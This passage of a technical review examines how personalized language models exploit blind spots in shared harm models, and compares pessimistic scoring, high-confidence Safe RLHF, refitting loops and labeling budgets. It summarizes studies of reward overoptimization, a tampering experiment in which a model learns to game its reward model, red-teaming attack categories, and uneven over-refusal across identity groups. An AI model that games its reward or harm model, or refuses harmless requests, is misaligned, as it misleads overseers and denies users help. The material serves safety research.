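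$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary is penalized more for changing $p$ and the effective reward approaches the mean; as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest possible reward. The three rules for combining an ensemble are therefore special cases or approximations of one formula. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ as in the RLHF objective for simplicity, but note that the two values could differ.

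Their paper covers only rewards. To adapt the formula, one can use the fact that a harm penalty enters the objective as $-\lambda c$, and put $-\lambda c$ in place of $r$. The effective harm score is then

$$\tilde c = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\lambda c/\beta}\big], \qquad \text{or } \; \mu_c + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2\beta} \; \text{ if } p \text{ is normal with mean } \mu_c$$

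A heavier harm penalty thus requires more caution. This fits the earlier result that underestimating an answer's harm by $\delta$ points makes the answer $\exp(\lambda\delta/\beta)$ times as likely. If $\delta$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, that factor averages $\exp(\lambda^2\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and the added term in $\tilde c$ reduces the answer's relative probability by exactly this factor.

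In the ensemble example, the five invented scores for Ben's letter were −1, −2, +2, −1.5 and −0.5, and only one member recognized the harm. The effective harm score is −0.5 at $\lambda/\beta = 0.1$, +0.56 at 1 and +1.84 at 10, so the letter becomes unacceptable once $\lambda/\beta$ exceeds about 0.5. The normal approximation gives +0.61 at 1 but +11.5 at 10, far above the highest member's score of +2. Hahami and colleagues show the corresponding problem for rewards. They still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of about 71%.

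The paper reports no experiments. It also leaves $k$ undetermined for a hard filter, which has no penalty weight. The formula works only if $\sigma$ reflects real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training undermines this, since a pair gets the same label whether 51% or 99% of people agree on it. They suggest training on the percentage who agree instead. Those labels would also help a harm model distinguish disagreement from lack of data.

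### Training that avoids uncertain scores

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and found that the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer. Their training method multiplies the penalty for moving away from the reference model by the variance of each answer's score. Doubling an answer's variance therefore doubles the penalty for making it more common.

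They trained 80 language models with this method and 80 without it. In one setup, the language model was GPT-2, the reward was the average of the ten reward models, and a larger reward model served as the truth. There, 29% of the ordinary runs ended below the reference model's quality, compared with 5% of the variance-aware runs, while average quality was statistically the same. The share of runs ending below the reference also fell in six other pairings of a small language model with a reward source. The largest drop was from 36% to 7%, and the smallest was from 48% to 41%.

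A developer who trains one model per user would value this, because each user gets the result of a single run. If the GPT-2 figures carried over, ordinary training would give 290 of 1,000 users a model worse than the reference, and the variance-aware method would give 50 users such a model.

However, the errors in these experiments were mostly of a harmless kind. In the six other pairings, a language model estimated the range of scores that a diverse population would give. Training used random scores from that range, and the midpoint of the range counted as the truth. The errors therefore came from simulated disagreement and averaged zero. The theorems of Banerjee and colleagues also assume independent errors that average zero. A harm model that underestimates the harm of all letters like Ben's violates this assumption.

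The method also discourages a model from making uncertain answers more common, but does little to remove those that the reference model already produces. A pessimistic harm score can be used to reject these answers.

### When caution came before the optimization

One experiment appears to show that pessimism backfires. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on human preferences with three strengths of pull toward the reference model. They then optimized each version against the average of three small reward models and used its accuracy on school mathematics problems as the measure of true performance. They measured damage by adding up how far the learned reward exceeded true performance, after rescaling both. The total was 31.1 for the weakest pull, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

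This kind of conservatism limits distance. Sahoo and colleagues measured the reward models' uncertainty but did not penalize it, so their result is not direct evidence about a pessimistic harm score.

The study by Sahoo and colleagues is also weak evidence about distance limits. They report a perfect rank correlation as statistically significant, but it rests on only three versions, and three unrelated numbers would fall in that order one time in six. The damage measure counts only the periods when the learned reward was ahead, and the learned reward was behind for most of the training. They explain the result by saying that a strong pull makes a model's answers less varied and so easier to exploit, but the three versions had nearly identical variety before optimization. They caution that the study needs more settings and more model families.

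The most conservative version wrote answers closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions did, but the three reward models disagreed slightly more about its answers. Similarity to a harm model's training data is therefore not a reliable sign that its scores are accurate.

### A guarantee about the average score

High-confidence Safe RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, handles uncertainty about whether a trained model meets its harm limit. It adds a safety margin in training and a test at the end. During training, it maximizes the reward subject to

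$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]$ are the mean and standard deviation of the learned harm scores over sampled answers, $\tau$ is the limit, and $K(\delta)$ grows as the permitted failure probability $\delta$ shrinks. The margin makes the model more likely to pass the test, which uses prompts kept out of training. The test computes an upper confidence limit for the average harm score and returns the model only if that limit is acceptable. Otherwise, the method returns no model.

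Suppose the scores of 4,000 test answers have a standard deviation of 3 points and $\delta$ is 10%. The upper limit is then about 0.06 above the average, so with $\tau = 0$ a model that averages −0.1 passes. Testing each user's model with $\delta$ divided by a million would give a guarantee for a million users at once and raise the margin only to about 0.25.

In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. Zero failures in 30 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised 10% maximum. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and five increasingly strict limits, ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest and the high-confidence version met all five, in one run each. GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model's answer less harmful on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

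The guarantee doesn't cover the harm model's errors. The theorem defines a safe model as one whose average learned harm score is within the limit, and the final test uses the same learned scores. The test accounts only for uncertainty from sampling prompts and answers. If the harm model gives every letter like Ben's a score of −1, a model that writes only such letters passes easily. The standard deviation in the training constraint doesn't help either, since it measures how much scores vary between answers. A familiar answer and an unfamiliar one with the same score affect it equally.

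The limit also has no fixed meaning, because the harm model learned only from comparisons, which don't set a zero point. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts have the same distribution as in training. Chittepu and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. RAD could stop very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it still relies on the harm model to identify harmful answers.

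To cover the harm model's errors, the test would need judgments from another source. If people check 300 randomly chosen answers from one user's model and find none harmful, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Doing this for a million users would take 300 million labels. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses human judgments during training. It estimates how close each model is to violating a safety limit directly from human ratings, without a learned reward model, and makes each update cautious enough that no intermediate model should cross the limit.

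### Confident errors

The pessimistic harm score can miss harmful text because a harm model can be wrong and still have low uncertainty. The final-layer method measures familiarity in the model's own representation of text. If that representation captures warmth and length but not the advice to let doses lapse, Ben's letter looks like any other kindly worded explanation. Suppose the developer had labeled many such explanations, so that $\sigma$ was 0.3, and the model scored the letter −1 when its true score was +3. The pessimistic score would then treat the letter exactly like the safe short note in the table, passing both until $k$ exceeds about 3.3 and rejecting both above that. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members share an error.

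Safety classifiers make confident errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Of the five that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Rescaling each model's confidence by a single number reduced the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but did not change any verdicts or how items ranked by confidence. The dedicated guards were better calibrated, though several missed more harm outside the categories their documentation covers.

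A second model that checks the harm model may not solve this. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On 13 datasets left out of training, the best model's estimates were still off by about 20 percentage points on average.

Some classifiers' scores show almost no uncertainty. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were zero or one. A version trained to output only the label had an average calibration gap of 4.3%, which rescaling reduced to 1.5%. The choice of classifier can therefore determine whether a developer has usable uncertainty estimates.

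Pessimism can still help despite this objection. In Hu's comparison, setting aside the items on which a model was least confident lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, though by different amounts, so low confidence identifies some mistakes. A developer may also be able to detect blind spots that depend on wording by having a language model reword a candidate answer in several styles, scoring each version, and treating the spread as $\sigma$. Eiras and colleagues found that a change of style alone can hide harm from a classifier, so a plainer version of Ben's letter might score as harmful. This is an inference from their result, and the method would fail where the harm model misjudges the advice in any wording.

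### Who pays for the caution

Pessimism also hurts some users more than others. People with common tastes want answers that are common in the harm model's training data, while people with unusual tastes want answers with a large $\sigma$, many of which are safe. In the table above, raising $k$ from 1 to 6.7 doesn't lower Ana's reward, but Ben gets the two-line reply instead of the kind explanation, even though the explanation is safe, and his reward falls from 3 to 1. In the earlier test of 10,000 health answers, a filter strict enough to reject every long, sympathetic answer would have removed the 38 harmful answers that had been missed, along with 60 safe ones. A more cautious harm model therefore takes the benefit of personalization away first from people like Ben, whom personalization is supposed to serve.

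Nobody appears to have measured how an uncertainty penalty affects different groups of users. Studies of language models that refuse harmless requests show that caution can affect groups unevenly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) told models to adopt 15 demographic identities while judging politeness and offensiveness. Averaged across models, false refusals were most common for the Black identity (14.67%) and the white one (12.34%), followed by the transgender and Muslim identities at about 8%. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models apply their safety rules too broadly to prominent identity groups, even on harmless prompts, but protect less against attacks on disabled people.

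In these results, models most often refuse prominent groups, which presumably appear often in safety training. Scarce data is therefore an unlikely cause of the refusals, and sensitivity to certain words is more plausible. An uncertainty penalty would probably add a different inequality by disadvantaging people whose requests are rare. The results also come from personas, so they reflect how models respond to a described identity, which may differ from how they treat real members of that group.

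A developer can make rejections less of a problem for users by changing what happens to a rejected answer. When its plan looks too uncertain, Wendl and colleagues' robot falls back on the cautious policy instead of stopping. Similarly, an assistant could return a safe reply in a common style, so that Ben loses the style he likes but still gets help. Sending uncertain answers to human reviewers would preserve more of his choices, but it would delay replies and expose his conversations to strangers. The reviews would also produce labels for the answers he wants, and enough labels would shrink $\sigma$ until the kind explanation passed again.

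## What does refitting on personalized outputs achieve?

When reviewers label answers that Ben's model wrote, the developer gets examples of the text on which the harm model is least reliable. In refitting, the developer regularly retrains the harm model on newly labeled outputs of the models it constrains, then optimizes those models again. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely run RLHF just once; they keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Nobody appears to have published results for this loop with many personalized models and one harm model, so the evidence comes from experiments with a single model and from calculation.

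For a population of users, one round has four steps:

1. Sample answers from the users' current models.
2. Ask people, or another judge that doesn't depend on the current harm model, to label each answer safe or harmful.
3. Retrain the harm model on the old and new labels together.
4. Optimize every user's model again under the new harm model.

If the current harm model supplied the labels in step 2, it would label Ben's letter safe, and retraining would reinforce the mistake. Using the harm model to choose which answers people review can cause a similar problem. Reviewers who see only answers that score near zero will never see a harmful letter that scores −8.

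In the invented health test, 1% of the reference model's outputs were long, sympathetic answers. Labeling one output from Ben's model is therefore about as useful for correcting this blind spot as labeling 100 from the reference model.

The new labels fix the blind spot only if the harm model can distinguish the harmful letters from the kind explanations. If its internal representation doesn't capture the advice, it learns one score for all long, sympathetic answers. In the health test, 40% of those answers were harmful, which gives a score of $\log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.4$, so the refitted model still accepts every letter.

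### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran the whole loop three times on one model. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt, crowdworkers labeled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new cost model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts | Mostly from public datasets | Red-teaming prompts added | More red-teaming prompts added |
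| Limit on the average harm score | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Pairs that the cost model ranked correctly | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Effect on the model's answers | Harm scores fell | Fewer answers scored as harmful | Helpfulness rose, and most answers stayed harmless |

Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the latest model, meaning they deliberately tried to make it misbehave, and kept the prompts that exposed weaknesses missing from the original collection. They sorted the successful attacks into four kinds, in which the model refused but included harmful details in the refusal, played a harmful role, argued for the advantages of something harmful, or followed a harmful instruction placed among other instructions. Their example of arguing for something harmful came from the model after round two, so refitting had not yet removed that weakness.

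The labels were independent of the cost model. Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidate crowdworkers after a test, checked at least 10% of each batch themselves, and required 90% agreement before accepting the batch.

The large fall in harmful answers over the three rounds is therefore good evidence that the whole procedure works on one model. It doesn't isolate the effect of refitting, because Dai and colleagues also widened the set of prompts and tightened the harm limit after the first round, and they didn't run a comparison that kept the first cost model throughout. The cost model became less accurate at separating safe from harmful answers after the first round, but the test data also changed, so the model itself may not have become worse. A more likely reason is that answers from a safer model to more deceptive prompts are harder to classify. The same difficulty would probably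 arise when refitting on personalized outputs, because each round removes the obvious failures first.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied refitting in a simulation like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. The learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and optimized against it.

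With a single round, the true reward fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence for all three ways of combining the labels. The learned and true rewards moved closer together, though the gains leveled off after the third round. Some overoptimization remained in every version.

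Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward model | Latest model, an ensemble of all models so far, or an average of their parameters | Little difference with the smallest models; ensembles improved with larger ones |
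| Starting point for optimization | Previous language model, a point between old and new, or the original base model | Restarting from the base model was most robust |

When training continued from the previous language model, the model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also supports keeping old data. Its language model did better when the reward model learned from both early data and new comparisons than when it learned from only one of them.

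For personalization, these results suggest retraining each user's adapter (the small set of trained parameters that turns the reference model into, for example, Ben's model) from scratch in every round. Dai and colleagues instead continued from the previous model and measured the KL penalty from it, so the distance from the original model could accumulate. The results also suggest keeping labels from past rounds, since a blind spot that one round closed might reopen without them.

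Restarting takes a lot of compute if every user has a trained adapter. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the full pipeline with a very small language model in about 35 hours on one graphics processor, or almost 9 hours per round. If each adapter took that long, a round for 1,000 users would take about 9,000 processor hours. Best-of-N has no adapters to retrain, so the new harm model takes effect as soon as it is ready.

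The study used one language model and no harm constraint, so it doesn't show what happens with many users. Old labels helped in that study because they came from earlier versions of the same model, trained for the same purpose. But labels on Ana's short answers may do very little to make the harm model more accurate on Ben's letters.

### When refitting repeats an error

Refitting can also go wrong on a single model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze a loop in which a language model exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. Suppose the reward model takes one training step on an answer $y$ with true value $U(y)$, using a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$. Its score for that answer then changes by approximately

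$$r_{\text{new}}(y) - r_{\text{old}}(y) \approx -\eta\,\big(r_{\text{old}}(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_{\text{old}}(y)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. An overrated answer therefore loses score once it enters the training data. A language model optimized with this in mind would avoid such answers, but ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed and pursues them.

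In one simulation, a small neural network had to learn a sharply peaked true reward from its 50 most recent examples. Ordinary refitting first moved toward the best action and then drifted away. Gauthier and colleagues found this collapse especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and ordinary refitting worked substantially better with a larger model. The same problem arises with Ben's letters if the harm model can't represent the difference between good and bad advice. Keeping only the 50 most recent examples also discards nearly all old data, which Wolf and colleagues found harmful.

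Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that marks down answers whose scores have just fallen. A practical version estimates an answer's remaining error from the change in its score between the last two reward models. They tested the correction with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another model to judge the answers to 817 questions. The practical version won 242 comparisons against ordinary refitting, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with access to the simulated judge's true preferences won 440 and lost 256. Both versions were compared with ordinary refitting, so the results don't show that refitting did worse than leaving the reward model alone. A developer could try the same correction on a harm model by raising the harm score further for answers whose score rose in the last refit, but this is untested.

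Pairwise comparisons can also teach a reward model to favor a feature that merely accompanies better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model to write better answers when it used the word "AI" and worse ones when it didn't. A judge that ranked the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness often preferred those with the word, and the reward model learned to reward the word itself. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%. None of the remedies tested, including repeated refitting, fully solved the problem without making the answers worse.

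Comparing two answers can't reveal a fault they share. If two of Ben's letters both encourage skipping doses, reviewers who compare them report only which is worse. Reviewers can catch the shared fault by labeling each letter safe or harmful, as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, or by comparing each letter with one from the reference model.

Even with good labels, repeated refitting may not converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem on models that change the data they later learn from, which guarantees steady convergence only if, among other conditions, a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Optimization can break this condition. With a hard filter and heavy selection, raising the letter's score from −0.1 to +0.1 changes Ben's answer from always the letter to never the letter. With a harm penalty, the same change divides the letter's relative probability by $\exp(0.2\lambda/\beta)$.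 Milder optimization, meaning a larger $\beta$, should therefore make successive rounds steadier.

### How a low average can hide a high individual rate

Suppose refitting lowers $\bar H$, the average share of accepted harmful answers, and all $M$ users contribute equally. No user's share $H_u$ can be negative, so

$$H_u \;\le\; \sum_{v=1}^{M} H_v \;=\; M\bar H$$

With 100 users and a pooled rate of 0.1%, one user's rate can be as high as 10% if the other 99 receive no harmful answers. With 1,000 users, it can be as high as 100%, so the pooled rate no longer limits the rate for an individual user.

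The pooled rate $\bar H$ still limits how many people are badly affected. At most a fraction $\bar H/\epsilon$ of users can have a rate of $\epsilon$ or more, so at a pooled rate of 0.1%, at most 1% of users can have a rate of 10% or more. In a population of a million, that could be 10,000 people. The training loss has the same weakness because it is also an average. A user who supplies 1% of the labels has only 1% of the influence on it, so the harm model can fit that user's answers badly with little increase in the loss.

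Grouping similar users strengthens the guarantee. If there are $G$ groups of equal size, each group's average is at most $G\bar H$. To see how closely individuals follow their group, take the exact solution of the RLHF objective with the same reference model and harm model for everyone. If two users' rewards differ by at most $\delta$ on every answer, the probabilities that their models give any answer differ by at most a factor of $e^{2\delta/\beta}$. Their harmful shares are then within that factor of each other, and every user in the group satisfies

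$$H_u \le e^{2\delta/\beta}\, G\, \bar H$$

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 users into 20 groups whose members' rewards differ by at most 0.1. With $\beta = 1$ and a pooled rate of 0.1%, no user's rate can exceed 2.4%, compared with a limit of 100% without groups. At $\beta = 0.1$, where optimization is ten times as strong, the limit rises to about 15%, because small differences in reward then lead to quite different answers. Using more groups would make the members of each more alike, but the limit also grows with the number of groups $G$. Low-rank rewards make this grouping practical, since a developer can compare users' weights on the common components.

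### When different users help each other

A shared harm model also spreads each repair to everyone. In the invented population of 10,000 users described earlier, 100 are each exposed to one of 50 blind spots. Suppose a developer audits 1,000 randomly chosen users and refitting fully closes every blind spot their models reach. Because users share blind spots, about 74 would remain exposed, compared with about 90 if each repair helped only the audited user. After three such rounds with different users, about 38 would remain exposed, compared with 70 without sharing. These figures assume that refitting opens no new blind spots and that repaired users don't move to another one.

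Variety can also help a developer learn where the line between safe and unsafe lies. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, learn a constraint by watching experts complete tasks safely. Their method knows the reward for each task, so it can work out which behavior would earn the most. If the expert passed up something more rewarding, the constraint probably forbids it. With the demonstrations from $K$ tasks, the method looks for a constraint $c$ that maximizes

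$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_k,c) - J(\pi^E_k,c)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi^E_k,c)\le 0 \ \text{ for every task } k$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the total cost that $c$ assigns to a behavior $\pi$, $\pi^E_k$ is the expert's behavior on task $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the learner's. The method alternates between choosing a constraint and training a learner on each task to earn as much reward as that constraint allows.

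Answers from a single task fit too many possible constraints. Suppose a careful doctor writes only Ana's answers and always sends the two-line reply. A rule that forbids "Yes, stop today" fits this evidence, but so does a rule that also forbids every long answer. If the doctor also writes Ben's answers and sends him the long, kind explanation, length can't be what makes an answer unsafe. Ben's reward ranks the letter above the explanation, so the doctor's choice suggests something is wrong with the letter.

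Kim and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A constraint learned from one of ten tasks included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking their maximum, also failed. One constraint learned from all ten tasks together roughly recovered the real walls. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that pooling labels worked better than combining small reward models. These results suggest that a developer should train one harm model on everybody's labels rather than merge models each trained on one user's labels.

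However, the demonstrations have to be safe, because the formula requires every expert's behavior to have a cost of at most zero. If the developer entered the outputs of Ben's model as demonstrations, the method would have to accept the letter, and the blind spot would become part of the constraint. An optimized personal model resembles the method's learner, which searches for whatever the current constraint permits, so its outputs are useful only after someone labels them.

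The number of tasks the guarantee needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But the guarantee holds on average over tasks, so one unusual task can still go badly, just as one user can fare badly when the pooled rate is low. Kim and colleagues' theorem needs as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action to identify the constraint exactly, which is far too many for text. Their experts also obeyed the true constraint, whereas people who write safe answers for Ben may disagree about what is safe.

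### Which answers to label

Labels are expensive, so a developer has to choose which answers to send for review. If one in a thousand of a model's answers is harmful, the developer would have to review about 3,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) assumes five minutes per comparison. At that speed, 3,000 labels would take one person more than six weeks of full-time work, and doing the same for each of 10,000 users would take about 1,200 years.

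A developer with a smaller budget has to accept less certainty about individuals. This table shows what 10,000 random labels can find:

| How the developer divides the labels | Labels per group | Harmful share found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| All users together | 10,000 | 0.03% or more |
| 20 groups | 500 | 0.6% or more |
| 200 groups | 50 | 5.8% or more |
| 10,000 individual users | 1 | 95% or more |

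Badly affected users are easier to find. If optimization has moved a user's model into a blind spot where 40% of its answers are harmful, a sample of six answers has a 95% chance of including a harmful one. Labeling six answers for each of 10,000 users would take one person about two and a half years, or a team of 30 about a month.

Random sampling gives unbiased rates but uses most labels on harmless answers. A developer could instead label the answers with the highest personal reward among those the harm model accepts, which are the ones best-of-N returns. This finds harm faster when the reward is higher for harmful answers, as the Beaver reward was in Wachi and colleagues' experiment. For a user whose reward resembles Skywork, the top-ranked answers contain less harm than random ones, but they are still the answers the user sees.

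Another option is to label the answers on which an ensemble disagrees most. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of summaries. They built ensembles of reward models from one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, and tried several rules for selecting 4,096 comparisons for training, each from 16 random candidates. Selecting by disagreement was not significantly better than selecting at random. Nor was selecting the comparisons on which a single model was least confident, or those to which a randomly chosen ensemble member gave the highest reward.

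They then tested the uncertainty estimates against a reward model trained on all the data, which they treated as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect the ensemble's members were too similar because all of them had the same pretraining, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that reward models with shared pretraining share errors. People also disagreed about many summaries, so the least-confident rule may have used labels on cases that people can't settle.

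Choosing answers carefully could still help despite this result. Earlier work in simulated robotics and video games, which Gleave and Irving cite, found that selecting by disagreement helped on about three-quarters of tasks. Gleave and Irving measured average accuracy on ordinary summaries and could choose only from existing pairs, whereas a developer refitting a harm model wants to find rare blind spots in new answers. Selecting by disagreement may be more useful for finding those blind spots, though not for correcting common errors.

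Differences among users already provide some exploration, because personal rewards lead models to different kinds of answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that ordinary online RLHF samples answers passively, relying on the language model's randomness to find new kinds. With personal rewards, a developer could choose which users' models to collect extra labels for, instead of choosing individual answers. Users whose models have moved farthest from the reference model, as measured by the coverage coefficient, are good candidates because the old training data cover their models' answers least.

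A mixture of random and targeted labels can serve both purposes if the developer corrects for how the answers were selected when estimating rates. If reviewers see every answer given to unusual users but only one in ten of those given to other users, each label on an answer to the other users should count ten times. Reviewers also make mistakes, so measuring how often the harm model is wrong requires a second, independent set of judgments, as in the two-anchor audit.

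### Delay and privacy

Between rounds, users keep receiving answers under the old harm model. If 100 exposed users each get one harmful answer a day, they get 3,000 in a 30-day round. Wolf and colleagues' simulated judge scored answers automatically, but Dai and colleagues' labels had to pass reviews by the labeling company and the researchers. A developer can shorten users' exposure by sampling from the new models before releasing them. With a hard filter, the developer can also switch to the new harm model before re-optimizing anyone's model. The filter will then reject more of the old models' answers, so users need a safe fallback reply.

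Labeling also exposes private conversations. The assistant's answers about Ben's medication, for example, reveal his illness to reviewers. The developer could instead have reviewers label his model's answers to prompts written for the purpose, which would show his style but not his questions. Those answers could still repeat personal details that he gave the assistant earlier. If rewards are weighted sums of common components, the developer could also invent users by choosing new weights between those of real people, then label the answers of the invented users' models. This would protect individuals but miss people whose tastes lie outside the usual range. Neither method helps with harm that depends on the reader, because reviewers need the hidden personal facts to recognize it.

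The most private option is to reuse existing labels, which is also faster because nobody has to read new answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each old example according to how likely the current language model is to write it, retrains the reward model, and repeats this as the language model changes. The paper reports a higher final reward than standard training, without any new labels.

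There is little relevant data to reweight when a user's tastes are unusual. If a model has a coverage coefficient $C$, $n$ reweighted labels are only about as informative as $n/C$ ordinary ones. In the health test, a model that writes only long, sympathetic answers has a coefficient of 96, so the 9,408 accepted answers are about as informative for it as 98 ordinary ones. If the reference model never wrote a letter like Ben's, no weighting of its answers can teach the harm model about such letters.
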